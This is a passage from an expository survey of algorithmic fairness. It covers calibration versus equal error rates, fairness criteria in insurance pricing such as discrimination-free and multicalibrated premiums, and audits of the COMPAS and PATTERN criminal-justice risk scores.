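The example of two groups of 50 people showed that a calibrated score can lead to labels with equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar establish when this is possible if a decision-maker labels everyone with a score of at least t as high-risk. In each group, the outcome rate must be at least t among people labelled high-risk and below t among those labelled low-risk. These conditions are necessary because the average of scores at or above t cannot be below t. They are sufficient because the builder can make the score calibrated by giving everyone the outcome rate for their group and label. The records must also be informative enough for both groups to reach the same pair of error rates, with a lottery if necessary.

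The worked example just meets these conditions. In group A, the builder draws lots among the 600 people with a 70% risk based on their records, and only 397 of them keep the high-risk label. In group B, all 200 people with a 70% risk keep the label, and a lottery adds 133 of the 800 people with a 20% risk.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 36% | 24% | 8.6% | 24% |
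| False-negative rate | 16% | 44% | 53% | 44% |
| PPV | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Score with a high-risk label | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Score with a low-risk label | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

These scores give equal error rates at any threshold between about 0.37 and 0.50. Outside that range, no calibrated score in this example can equalize error rates unless the decision-maker labels everyone or no one high-risk. The builder therefore has to know the threshold, which depends on how the decision-maker weighs the two errors. A threshold of 0.4, for example, suits a judge who thinks a false positive is two-thirds as bad as a false negative. Reich and Vijaykumar can allow for a range of thresholds, but this makes the conditions harder to meet and the score less accurate.

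The score becomes considerably less accurate. Its mean squared error rises from 0.18 to 0.207, and the total in the identity rises from 0.0375 to 0.0431. The full method also searches for the most accurate score that produces the chosen labels, so it can lose somewhat less accuracy than this simple version. A high-risk label is now right for 70% of the people who get it in A and 50% in B. The result also depends on the judge having no better information than the score. A judge who read the files would find 133 people in B labelled high-risk despite a 20% risk, and 203 in A labelled low-risk despite a 70% risk.

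More informative records widen the range of thresholds at which a calibrated score can have equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar obtained equal error rates from a calibrated score based on COMPAS scores, at a threshold of 0.54. This is consistent with the failure that Pleiss and colleagues reported, because Reich and Vijaykumar equalised the error rates of the labels, while Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalise average scores.

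McNamara (2019) points out in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* that when error rates are equal and labels are informative but imperfect, the groups differ less in how often they are labelled high-risk than in how often the outcome occurs. In the table, the new labels go to 39.7% of A and 33.3% of B, a gap of 6 points, while the base rates differ by 20. This is a fault if the recorded difference in base rates is real, because the labels then understate it. But if the difference comes partly from data collection that disadvantages one group, for instance because the police watch that group more closely, shrinking it may correct some of the distortion.

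### People who respond to the rule

All of these results take the base rates as given. But equal base rates are one of the two exceptions to the theorem, and a rule can change how people behave. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide whether to comply with some requirement, such as a tax law, knowing that an algorithm will later judge them. A favourable decision is worth r to a person, and complying has a private cost c. If people who comply get the favourable decision with probability T and people who do not comply get it with probability F, a person complies when

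r·(T − F) ≥ c.

The designer first adds randomness to the decisions so that T and F are the same in both groups, which gives error-rate balance. The designer then adjusts r, the stakes, separately for each group until the same share of each group complies. Base rates and error rates are now equal, so a favourable decision is equally reliable in both groups and predictive parity holds too. In the model this always works, however much the groups differ in their costs or in the quality of their data.

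The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. In one example, the costs of complying are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the mean is 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. Without any incentive, 50% of X and 16% of Y comply. Equal stakes cannot close the gap, because at every level of incentive fewer people in Y find it worthwhile to comply. If T − F is 0.5, making the favourable decision worth 2 to members of Y and nothing to members of X brings both groups to 50%. Positive stakes for X would also work, as long as those for Y were suitably higher.

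Equal stakes are enough in some other cases. If X's costs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and Y's stay as before, a strong enough common incentive brings compliance to 84% in both groups. But if Y's mean cost is −1, so that most of its members would comply without an incentive, the only common stakes that equalise compliance are negative. They penalise compliance, reducing it from 50% in X and 84% in Y to 16% in both.

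The argument holds only if people know the rule and can still change the outcome it predicts. Penn and Patty say it does not apply to past criminal history or medical diagnoses, which no incentive can alter. A prisoner can do little to change a parole score based mostly on earlier convictions. The designer would also have to know how the burden of complying varies within each group, which is hard to observe.

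### Outcomes that are amounts

The impossibility proofs assume a yes-or-no outcome. Insurers also predict amounts, such as the cost of a year's claims, for which the conflict is not inevitable. Elzayn and Goldin construct a counterexample, adapted here to dollar amounts. Suppose that drivers' yearly costs are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, and that an insurer can tell only whether a driver is in the lower-cost or higher-cost half. It predicts $250 for drivers in the lower-cost half and $750 for those in the higher-cost half. One group makes up 90% of the higher-cost half and 10% of the lower-cost half, but within each half the groups have the same spread of costs.

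The groups' average costs are $700 and $300. The predictions are wrong by $125 on average, but they are calibrated, since drivers with a prediction of $750 cost $750 on average in either group. They are also balanced, because two drivers with the same actual cost always belong to the same half and get the same prediction. With a yes-or-no outcome, the same arrangement would require one score for everyone with the outcome and another for everyone without it, and calibration would then force those scores to be 1 and 0. When the outcome is an amount, people with the same score can still have different actual costs, so the predictions don't have to be perfect.

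The example works only with a feature that accounts for the whole difference between the groups and a prediction that jumps by $500 when the actual cost goes from $499 to $501. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns if a group's share of people rises or falls steadily with the actual amount, and the average prediction changes by no more than the actual amount does between any two amounts. Models that pull extreme predictions towards the average tend to meet the second condition, so many ordinary cost models may face the conflict.

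Accuracy also offers less protection when outcomes are amounts, because the total then depends on whether prediction errors cluster at the amounts where one group is concentrated. A more accurate model can raise the total by increasing that overlap, although the mean squared error still sets an upper limit on the total.

### Whether a list of criteria can certify fairness

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria, however long, is enough for an auditor to certify that an algorithm is fair. Each criterion in their theorem compares the average of some quantity between two groups, such as the share of people who score above 50%. If the groups' data differ in any way, an algorithm that meets every criterion on a finite list will fail some other criterion of the same kind. For example, two groups may have equal shares above 50% but unequal shares above 80%, and adding a check at 80%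 still leaves the shares above 90% unchecked.

They also show that such pairs of groups exist for every list of criteria. For a list of m criteria, they divide the possible records into m + 2 regions and change how many members of one group fall in each. Keeping all m averages and the group's size unchanged imposes m + 1 equations on m + 2 unknowns, so some change satisfies them all and leaves the groups different.

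Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal. Its standard for certification is very demanding, because the two groups' data must have identical distributions. The criterion that fails may concern a feature that affects no decision, and Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the use. Checking is still useful, because well-chosen criteria steadily reduce the largest difference that could remain. An auditor who has settled on a limited class of comparisons can also certify all of them with a finite list. The theorem applies only to data that can take infinitely many values. A score reported as a whole number from 1 to 10 can take only ten, so equal shares above each of nine thresholds prove that two groups have the same distribution of scores.

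## Actuarial models of a fair insurance premium

An insurer that misjudges a customer charges them more or less than their claims will cost, whereas a parole board that misjudges someone gives them a wrong label. Actuaries judged the fairness of prices long before the debate over algorithms, and their traditional standard is much closer to calibration than to equal error rates.

### From expected claims to a premium

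A car or home insurer starts from a customer's expected claims for the coming year, like the $600 in the earlier example of young drivers. *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) distinguishes three amounts. The pure premium is the customer's true expected claims, which nobody can observe. The technical premium is the insurer's best estimate of that amount, for internal use. The commercial premium is what the customer pays for the cover, before taxes, commissions and expenses, and it often ignores some of the information used to calculate the technical premium. In a large portfolio, claims above and below expectation roughly cancel out, so an insurer that charges everyone their expected claims collects about enough to pay the actual claims.

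Life insurance needs a further step because premiums and benefits can be decades apart. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (Lim, Xu and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual method. The insurer converts all future payments to their value today, weights each by its probability, and sets the premium so that the total for premiums equals the total for benefits. For example, a two-year policy pays 10,000 at the end of the year in which the customer dies. The chance of death is 1% in the first year and 2% in the second for someone who survives the first, and interest is 3%. The expected benefit is worth 284 today. The customer pays one premium now and has a 99% chance of paying another in a year, so an annual premium of 145 makes the expected premiums worth the same amount.

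Insurers then add a margin for uncertainty, and some charge more to customers who seem willing to pay more. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) warns that these additions can discriminate even if the estimate of expected claims does not. The models below cover only expected claims.

### Actuarial fairness and solidarity

Actuarial fairness is the principle that a premium should equal the insured person's expected claims. Insurers defend it mainly by citing adverse selection, the tendency of low-risk customers to leave when they have to pay the same as high-risk ones. Suppose 50 customers cost the insurer 100 each, another 50 cost 300 each, and everyone pays 200. If half of the low-risk customers drop their cover, the average cost of those who remain rises to 233. The insurer has to raise its price, which gives the other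 low-risk customers more reason to leave. Where cover is compulsory, they cannot drop it, but a rival insurer that can identify them may offer them a premium of 110.

Insurers also object to the cross-subsidy itself, in which low-risk customers pay part of the cost of insuring high-risk ones. They also argue that risk-based prices encourage people to take care. This argument works for speeding but not for age or sex, which a premium cannot change.

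The opposing principle, solidarity, is that members of a pool should share losses so that people at high risk through no fault of their own can still afford cover. Ireland's private health insurers, for example, must charge everyone on a plan the same premium regardless of health. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, note that this arrangement depends on an effective scheme for evening out risks between insurers.

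### The fairness criteria in money

A small example shows how the criteria apply to premiums. Half of an insurer's customers belong to group a and half to group b, and they live in two districts of equal size. District 1 is 80% a and district 2 is 80% b. Expected claims are:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 100 | 200 |
| District 2 | 160 | 260 |

Average expected claims are 112 for group a, 248 for group b and 180 overall.

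Calibration within groups means that, at every premium level, each group's premiums equal its own claims on average. That is, E[Y | π = p, G = g] = p, where Y is a customer's claims in money, π is the premium and G is the group. Actuaries use a weaker condition, autocalibration, which does not depend on the group. Customers who pay 300 must together average 300 in claims, even if those from one group average more.

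Demographic parity requires groups to have equal average premiums or, in a stricter version, equal distributions of premiums. As with risk scores, it conflicts with calibration whenever the groups' average claims differ.

Error-rate balance is harder to apply. An insurer's price has no threshold, so it produces no false positives. Boonen and colleagues instead compare the average premiums of people in different groups who had the same actual claims. Lim and colleagues observe that such comparisons are natural when outcomes fall into a few categories but difficult when claims and premiums can take any value. For example, an insurer may have only one customer whose claims came to exactly 1,340, which leaves no one in another group to compare with that customer.

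Customers with no claims are usually the largest set with identical claims, but a claim-free year is weak evidence of low risk. Suppose every claim in the example costs 1,000, so that expected claims of 100 mean a 10% chance of claiming. If everyone pays their expected claims, claim-free customers pay 111 on average in group a and 247 in group b, almost the same as the averages for the whole groups. Equalising premiums among claim-free customers would therefore come close to demographic parity. Comparing people with the same *expected* claims would avoid this problem, but nobody can observe expected claims, and a price equal to the insurer's own estimate would automatically pass a test based on that estimate.

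### Leaving the group out

If the law forbids the insurer to use group membership, as EU law does with sex, the simplest response is to delete that variable from the data. The insurer then charges everyone in a district that district's average claims, which are 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120 in district 1 and 0.2 × 160 + 0.8 × 260 = 240 in district 2.

The gap between these prices is 120, yet living in district 2 adds only 60 to anyone's expected claims. The other 60 arises because the share of group b is 60 percentage points higher there and members of b cost 100 more. The district has become a proxy for the group. In general, the price for a customer with permitted features x is

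price(x) = Σ μ(x, g) · P(g | x),

where μ(x, g) is the expected claims of someone with those features in group g, and the sum runs over the groups. The term P(g | x) is the chance that someone with those features belongs to group g. An insurer applies it implicitly whenever it averages claims by district, even if it has never recorded anyone's group. This is proxy discrimination in the actuarial sense, and it requires no intention to discriminate.

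Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give an example using invented health-insurance data in which 85% of smokers are women and women claim more often than men. When sex is left out, smokers appear to make 30% more claims than non-smokers. If 45% of each group were women, as in the whole portfolio, the difference would be 9%, so most of the apparent effect of smoking comes from the higher share of women among smokers.

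### The discrimination-free premium

Lindholm and colleagues propose replacing P(g | x) with P(g), the group's share of all customers. The formula becomes

price(x) = Σ μ(x, g) · P(g).

The groups in the example are equally large, so the price is (100 + 200)/2 = 150 in district 1 and (160 + 260)/2 = 210 in district 2. The gap between the two prices is now 60, the part that the district itself explains.

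| Premium | District 1 | District 2 | Average, group a | Average, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, using the group | 100 (a), 200 (b) | 160 (a), 260 (b) | 112 | 248 |
| Group left out | 120 | 240 | 144 | 216 |
| Discrimination-free | 150 | 210 | 162 | 198 |
| Same for everyone | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |

The premiums in all four rows average 180 per customer. The discrimination-free premium is not calibrated by group, and its average differs between groups. Group a pays an average of 162 against claims of 112, and group b pays 198 against claims of 248.

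An insurer could call any of the other three rows actuarially fair, because each equals expected claims given some set of information: district and group, district alone, or nothing at all. Actuarial fairness therefore doesn't determine which information an insurer should use. The discrimination-free premium does not equal expected claims given any of these sets. People who pay 150 have average claims of 120, and those who pay 210 have average claims of 240, so the premium is not even autocalibrated. If only one insurer adopted the formula, a rival that left group out of its pricing could charge 120 in district 1 and take the profitable customers. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge the risk of adverse selection but do not model the market.

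They do address another problem, which is that total premiums may not match total claims. The totals match in the example because belonging to b adds 100 in both districts. If members of b in district 2 cost 300 instead of 260, claims would average 196, but the formula would give prices of 150 and 230, which average only 190. One remedy is to change the weights. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that the weights need not be the groups' actual shares and can be chosen to make the totals match. In the changed example, a weight of 55% on group b gives prices of 155 and 237, which average 196.

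### Proxy discrimination and unequal averages

In *What is fair?*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a test for proxy discrimination. The test compares two portfolios that have the same expected claims for each kind of customer, the same group shares and the same district sizes, but differ in who lives where. A price avoids proxy discrimination if it is the same in both portfolios. They prove that a price that passes the test may still violate demographic parity, equalized odds or predictive parity, and that a price that satisfies demographic parity may still fail the test.

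Swapping where the two groups live in the example demonstrates both points for demographic parity. Suppose district 1 is now 80% b and district 2 is 80% a, with expected claims for each kind of customer unchanged. Leaving group out of the model gives a price of 180 in both districts. The groups' average premiums are equal, but only because the higher-cost group lives mostly in the lower-cost district. The discrimination-free prices are still 150 in district 1 and 210 in district 2, so group a now pays 198 on average and group b pays 162, although a's average claims are 148 and b's are 212. Preventing district from acting as a proxy for group has created a gap in average premiums, and the group with lower claims pays more.

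In their earlier *Discussion*, Lindholm and colleagues describe a portfolio in which group membership makes no difference to claims once the insurer knows the permitted features. The natural price for this portfolio fails all three group criteria. It violates demographic parity because the permitted feature that determines average claims is slightly correlated with the group. They object that a regulator enforcing parity would forbid one insurer to use this feature but allow it for another whose customers happened to show no such correlation.

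Predictive parity fails in that portfolio because claims vary more around the price in some groups than in others. This failure is less troubling. Average claims at each price are the same in every group, so the price satisfies calibration within groups as defined above. Whether the price is fair depends on whether fairness concerns only the average claim or also how much claims vary.

Evidence from real portfolios is limited. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) reports an analysis of motor-insurance data by the same researchers. In that analysis, young members of one ethnic minority would pay more under standard pricing models than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices.

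### Multicalibration

Denuit and colleagues recommend multicalibration for insurers that are allowed to use a sensitive characteristic and want to show that they use it responsibly. Multicalibration applies calibration within groups to premiums, so that in every group of interest, each premium matches the expected claims of the customers who pay it. Customers who pay the same premium then get the same expected benefit from their policy, whatever their group.

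To achieve this, the insurer can replace any existing premium with the average claims of people who both pay that premium and belong to the same group. In the example, members of group a who pay 120 have average claims of 100, and members of group b who pay 120 have average claims of 200, so their corrected premiums are 100 and 200. Making the same correction in district 2 restores the best-estimate prices in the first row of the table.

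The new premium depends on the group, so insurers cannot charge it where the law forbids pricing by group. Denuit and colleagues prove that a premium that ignores the group can be multicalibrated only if, at each price, the average claim is the same in every group. A ban on using a characteristic therefore generally prevents insurers from calibrating premiums with respect to it.

Real portfolios have many prices and some small groups, so the averages can be unreliable. Denuit and colleagues sort premiums into ten bands and calculate each group's average error in each band. Where a group has little data, they pull its error towards the average for the whole band. They then correct the premiums by a fifth of the error and repeat until the corrections are negligible.

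They tested the method on 677,991 French motor policies, using vehicle age as the sensitive feature. Multicalibration reduced a measure of prediction error from 36,311 to 33,780, which supports their view that it can improve accuracy. However, autocalibration alone reduced the error to 33,883, about 96% of the improvement. Adding multicalibration also made the premiums somewhat worse at ranking customers by risk. Because vehicle age was only a stand-in for traits such as ethnicity or disability, the test does not show how large the corrections for those traits would be.

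### Recent proposals for trading off the aims

*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) presents a method that lets a regulator choose a point between actuarial fairness and solidarity. Within each class of customers with the same permitted features, the lowest premium must be at least α times the highest. Each class's premiums must also cover its expected claims, which the discrimination-free premium fails to do in district 2. The method uses the premiums that predict claims best within these two limits.

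In the worked example, any α up to 0.5 leaves the best-estimate prices unchanged. An α of 0.8 gives prices of 117 for group a and 146 for group b in district 1, and 201 and 252 in district 2. These prices bring in about 182 per customer, slightly more than the claims. At an α of 1, everyone in a district pays the same, 120 in district 1 and 240 in district 2. These are the premiums with the group left out, so the "solidarity" end of the scale is what Lindholm and colleagues call proxy discrimination. No value of α gives prices of 150 and 210.

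A high α reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on the data. In a US health-insurance dataset with sex as the sensitive characteristic, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean squared error rose only from 10.4 to 10.7 when α went from 0.6 to 0.8. In one of their simulated portfolios, the error more than doubled.

Boonen and colleagues combine two pricing models with four aims: accuracy, equal average premiums, similar prices for similar people, and prices that would stay the same if the customer's sex were different. They search for mixtures of the models that cannot do better on one aim without doing worse on another, then pick one using weights that a regulator or insurer could change. On 100,000 motor policies, women's average premium was 74% of men's under the best-estimate model and 94% under the chosen mixture. The typical prediction error rose by only 0.8%, from 459 to 463. This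 small rise is weak evidence that the premiums stayed accurate, because most of the error in predicting a single year's claims is due to chance, and premiums can shift a good deal without changing it much.

One of the two models removes the part of each permitted feature that sex predicts. Boonen and colleagues describe the final prices as gender-free, but adjusting a new customer's features requires knowing that customer's sex. Lindholm and colleagues object in *What is fair?* that adjustments of this kind bring back direct discrimination. Applied to the district in the worked example, the adjustment gives both groups an average premium of 180. In district 1, however, members of group a pay 168 and members of group b pay 132, even though those in group b cost twice as much.

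Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, examine what insurers must give up in such compromises. They separate the choice of which customers share a price class from the surcharges and rebates the insurer then applies to each class. If everyone pays exactly their expected claims, the classes must differ in their group make-up by at least a certain amount. In the worked example, this minimum is the largest difference possible, because the four kinds of customer have four different expected costs and each class therefore contains only one group. Merging the classes into districts makes their group make-up more alike, but leaves some customers paying 80 above or below their expected claims.

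Surcharges and rebates can change what each group pays on average only if the groups are unevenly spread across the classes. If both districts were half a and half b, group a would pay 50 more than its claims on average, and moving money between the districts could not reduce this. Whether the surcharges and rebates balance also depends on the population. Suppose a regulator fixed prices at 150 and 210, which balance nationally because the districts are equally large. An insurer with 70% of its customers in district 2, and the same mix of groups within each district, would lose 12 per customer.

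*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) keeps the insurer's usual pricing rule but adjusts the probabilities that go into it. Insurers often have to consider several protected characteristics at once, so the paper combines the adjustments using a barycentre, a kind of average of probability distributions.

### Data on the protected characteristic

Most of these methods require the insurer, or someone working for it, to know which group each customer belongs to. Some need this information only to build the model, while others also need it to quote each price.

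| Premium | Group needed to build it? | Group needed to quote a price? |
|---|---|---|
| Group left out | No | No |
| Same for everyone | No | No |
| Discrimination-free | Yes | No |
| Multicalibrated by group | Yes | Yes, in general |
| α-fair | Yes, if α is below 1 | Yes, if α is below 1 |
| Features adjusted for the group | Yes | Yes |

Boonen and colleagues report that many EU insurers respond to the ban on sex-based pricing by not collecting customers' sex. This protects privacy, but it prevents the insurer from calculating the discrimination-free premium or measuring how much its prices depend on proxies for sex.

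Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, suggest leaving the sensitive information with a trusted third party, which may hold only deliberately distorted records. The insurer sends it claims and permitted features and receives prices in return. Anyone who knows how the records were distorted can recover group-level statistics without learning any individual's true group. For example, if a random 20% of the labels in district 1 were wrong, 68% of customers there would appear to belong to group a, and anyone who knew the error rate could calculate the true share, 80%. Zhang and colleagues also provide a method for cases where the error rate is unknown.

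## Audits of risk scores used in criminal justice

The proofs do not show how unequal the errors are for any score in use, or how much of the inequality a better score could remove. To find out, auditors collect the scores an agency gave, wait a year or more, and compare them with new arrests. The best-known audit is of COMPAS, and the argument over it prompted Chouldechova's proof. Below, "reoffended" usually means "was arrested again."

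### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), reporters at the US non-profit newsroom ProPublica, accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains how they tested COMPAS.

The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They used names and dates of birth to match these people to court and jail records up to 1 April 2016. When they checked 400 randomly chosen cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

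The reporters used a new arrest within two years as the outcome, following the period given in the manual of Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. COMPAS calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to the manual, supervision agencies are more interested in these scores than in low ones. After the reporters removed people whose records covered too short a period, 7,214 remained, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

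| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False-positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were 1.7 times as likely as Black defendants to have been labeled low risk.

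COMPAS also has a separate score for violent crime, which showed the same pattern. Its false-positive rates were 38% for Black and 18% for white defendants, and its false-negative rates were 38% and 63%. Its higher-risk labels were also much less reliable, as only 21% of the Black defendants and 17% of the white defendants who received one had a new arrest for a violent offence.

An earlier audit found a similar gap in another commercial score, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army studied 532 men in a work-release programme. The score wrongly classified 42.7% of the African American men as high-risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men and 25% of the Hispanic men. ProPublica adopted his method of counting errors in a simple table for each group.

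### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe published a critique, objecting mainly that comparing false-positive rates ignores the difference in base rates, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The company preferred to measure how often each label was wrong. The higher-risk label was wrong for 37% of the Black defendants who received it and 41% of the white defendants. By this measure, COMPAS came close to predictive parity, with a small difference in favour of Black defendants.

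Northpointe also argued that COMPAS ranks people equally well in both groups. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a person who reoffends has a higher score than a person who does not. A score with no information has an AUC of 50%. ProPublica's calculation, which used a closely related measure, gave 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. An earlier Northpointe study had found 69% and 67%. Equal AUCs do not imply equal error rates, because AUC does not depend on how many people in each group score above the threshold.

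ProPublica answered Northpointe's critique point by point. One complaint was that counting medium scores as higher-risk inflated the false-positive rates. With only high scores counted, the rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. ProPublica emphasised that the ratio had grown from two to three, although the difference had shrunk from 21 percentage points to 11. Chouldechova adds that the higher threshold is hard to reconcile with estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and 15 times as harmful as a false positive, which favour a low threshold.

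ProPublica responded to the point about base rates by citing likelihood ratios, which show how much a higher-risk label raises the odds that someone will reoffend. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica wrongly concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. By the figures in its own table, the label raises the odds for Black defendants from 1.06 to 1.06 × 1.61 = 1.71, a probability of 63%, and for white defendants from 0.65 to 0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45, a probability of 59%. If a label is equally reliable in two groups with different base rates, its likelihood ratios must differ, so the gap between the ratios reflects the same conflict between calibration and equal error rates and is not separate evidence of bias.

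ProPublica also ran a regression, which found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge and whether they later reoffended. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after similar adjustments. But neither regression included defendants' answers to COMPAS's questionnaire and interview. If those answers help to predict reoffending and differ between the groups, a calibrated score would also show this kind of gap.

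Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS was roughly calibrated across the two groups, as Flores and two colleagues had found in a separate reply to ProPublica. This undermines ProPublica's statement that COMPAS often rated Black defendants as riskier than they were. At each risk level, Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants. ProPublica's finding about error rates still holds, and Northpointe's figures do not contradict it.

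### How much of the gap was forced

Chouldechova's identity can be used to estimate how much of the gap in false-positive rates came from base rates. Under this identity, a group's false-positive rate is the product of its odds of reoffending, its number of false positives per true positive, and the share of its reoffenders labeled higher-risk.

For all 7,214 defendants together, the PPV was 61% and the false-negative rate was 37%. Suppose both figures had been the same for Black and white defendants. The false-positive rates would then have been

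- Black defendants: 1.06 × 0.64 × 0.63 = 43%
- White defendants: 0.65 × 0.64 × 0.63 = 26%

Even if the label had been equally reliable in both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the difference in base rates would have produced a gap of 17 points. The actual gap was 21 points.

Northpointe could have closed the gap in false-positive rates only by creating another disparity. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false-positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while keeping the PPV at 59%, would have raised the share of Black reoffenders that COMPAS missed from 28% to about 70%.

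COMPAS departed slightly from predictive parity, which narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between the groups. If the PPV had been 61% in both groups and the false-negative rates had stayed the same, the false-positive rates would have been 49% and 22%. The score ranked people poorly in both groups, and more accurate prediction would have reduced the total imbalance in error rates.

### An error in the data

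Hundreds of researchers have based claims about fairness on the files that ProPublica released, but those files contain a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates when defendants were scored. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly removed these people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. As a result, the data wrongly included 998 reoffenders.

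Removing them lowers the two-year base rate for all defendants from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effects by race are:

| | Black: original | Black: corrected | White: original | White: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The false-positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had selected those people correctly. The false-negative rates barely change, because the extra reoffenders had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders.

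ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Base rates also still explain it, since repeating the calculation with the corrected figures gives false-positive rates of 43% and 25%. The correction weakens Northpointe's case more, because the difference in PPV grows from four points to six and the higher-risk label was wrong for about half of the white defendants who received it. Northpointe had used the same files in its critique without noticing the mistake.

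Barenstein also found that ProPublica had left out 756 people for no apparent reason. He left them out as well, to keep his results comparable, so their effect is unknown.

### Scores for women and men

COMPAS was nearly calibrated by race but not by sex. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who interpreted the rating the same way for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

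The federal courts' score for people on supervision after a conviction, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), had the same weakness. Chouldechova reports early findings that it was calibrated by race but not by sex. The racial finding comes from Skeem and Lowenkamp, who studied about 34,000 people under federal supervision. Black people's average PCRA score was 0.34 standard deviations higher than white people's, a difference Skeem and Lowenkamp did not attribute to bias. In Broward County, the corresponding difference in COMPAS scores was 0.60.

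A score's builder can correct miscalibration by sex by using separate scales for men and women, as the US federal prison system does with PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN on 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September 2019. Within three years, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women had a new arrest or returned to federal custody. Among people labeled higher-risk, the figures were 68% for men and 61% for women, a smaller difference than in Broward County. The error rates differed much more, with a false-positive rate of 29% for men and 11% for women, and a false-negative rate of 30% for men and 64% for women.

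Most women who went on to reoffend thus had a lower-risk label, which lets prisoners earn 15 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. Other prisoners can earn only 10 days.

### PATTERN and race

The National Institute of Justice also compared racial and ethnic groups. The last column below shows how each group's chance of reoffending differed from that of white people of the same sex with the same score. A negative figure means that PATTERN overestimated the group's risk relative to white people.

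| General score | Base rate | PPV | FPR | FNR | Difference at same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 43% | 72% | 19% | 37% | – |
| Black men | 50% | 66% | 41% | 23% | −6.6 points |
| Hispanic men | 42% | 66% | 23% | 39% | −4.3 points |
| Asian men | 28% | 67% | 12% | 37% | −9.3 points |
| Native American men | 72% | 83% | 41% | 25% | +12.5 points |
| White women | 34% | 63% | 11% | 64% | – |
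| Black women | 27% | 54% | 13% | 57% | −7.9 points |
| Hispanic women | 28% | 57% | 9% | 69% | −4.4 points |

The gap in false-positive rates between Black and white men is 22 points, almost the same as in the COMPAS audit, but base rates explain much less of it. If both groups had a PPV of 68% and a false-negative rate of 30%, the identity would give false-positive rates of 33% and 25%, a gap of eight points. Part of the rest arises because the label is less reliable for Black men. With a PPV of 68% for both groups and the actual false-negative rates, the gap would have been about 14 points instead of 22. The proofs do not show that this difference was unavoidable, because it comes from a failure of predictive parity.

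Black women reoffended less often than white women, so with equal PPVs and false-negative rates they would also have had a lower false-positive rate, about 8% compared with 12% for white women. Their actual rate was slightly higher than white women's, so the difference in base rates cannot have made this gap unavoidable.

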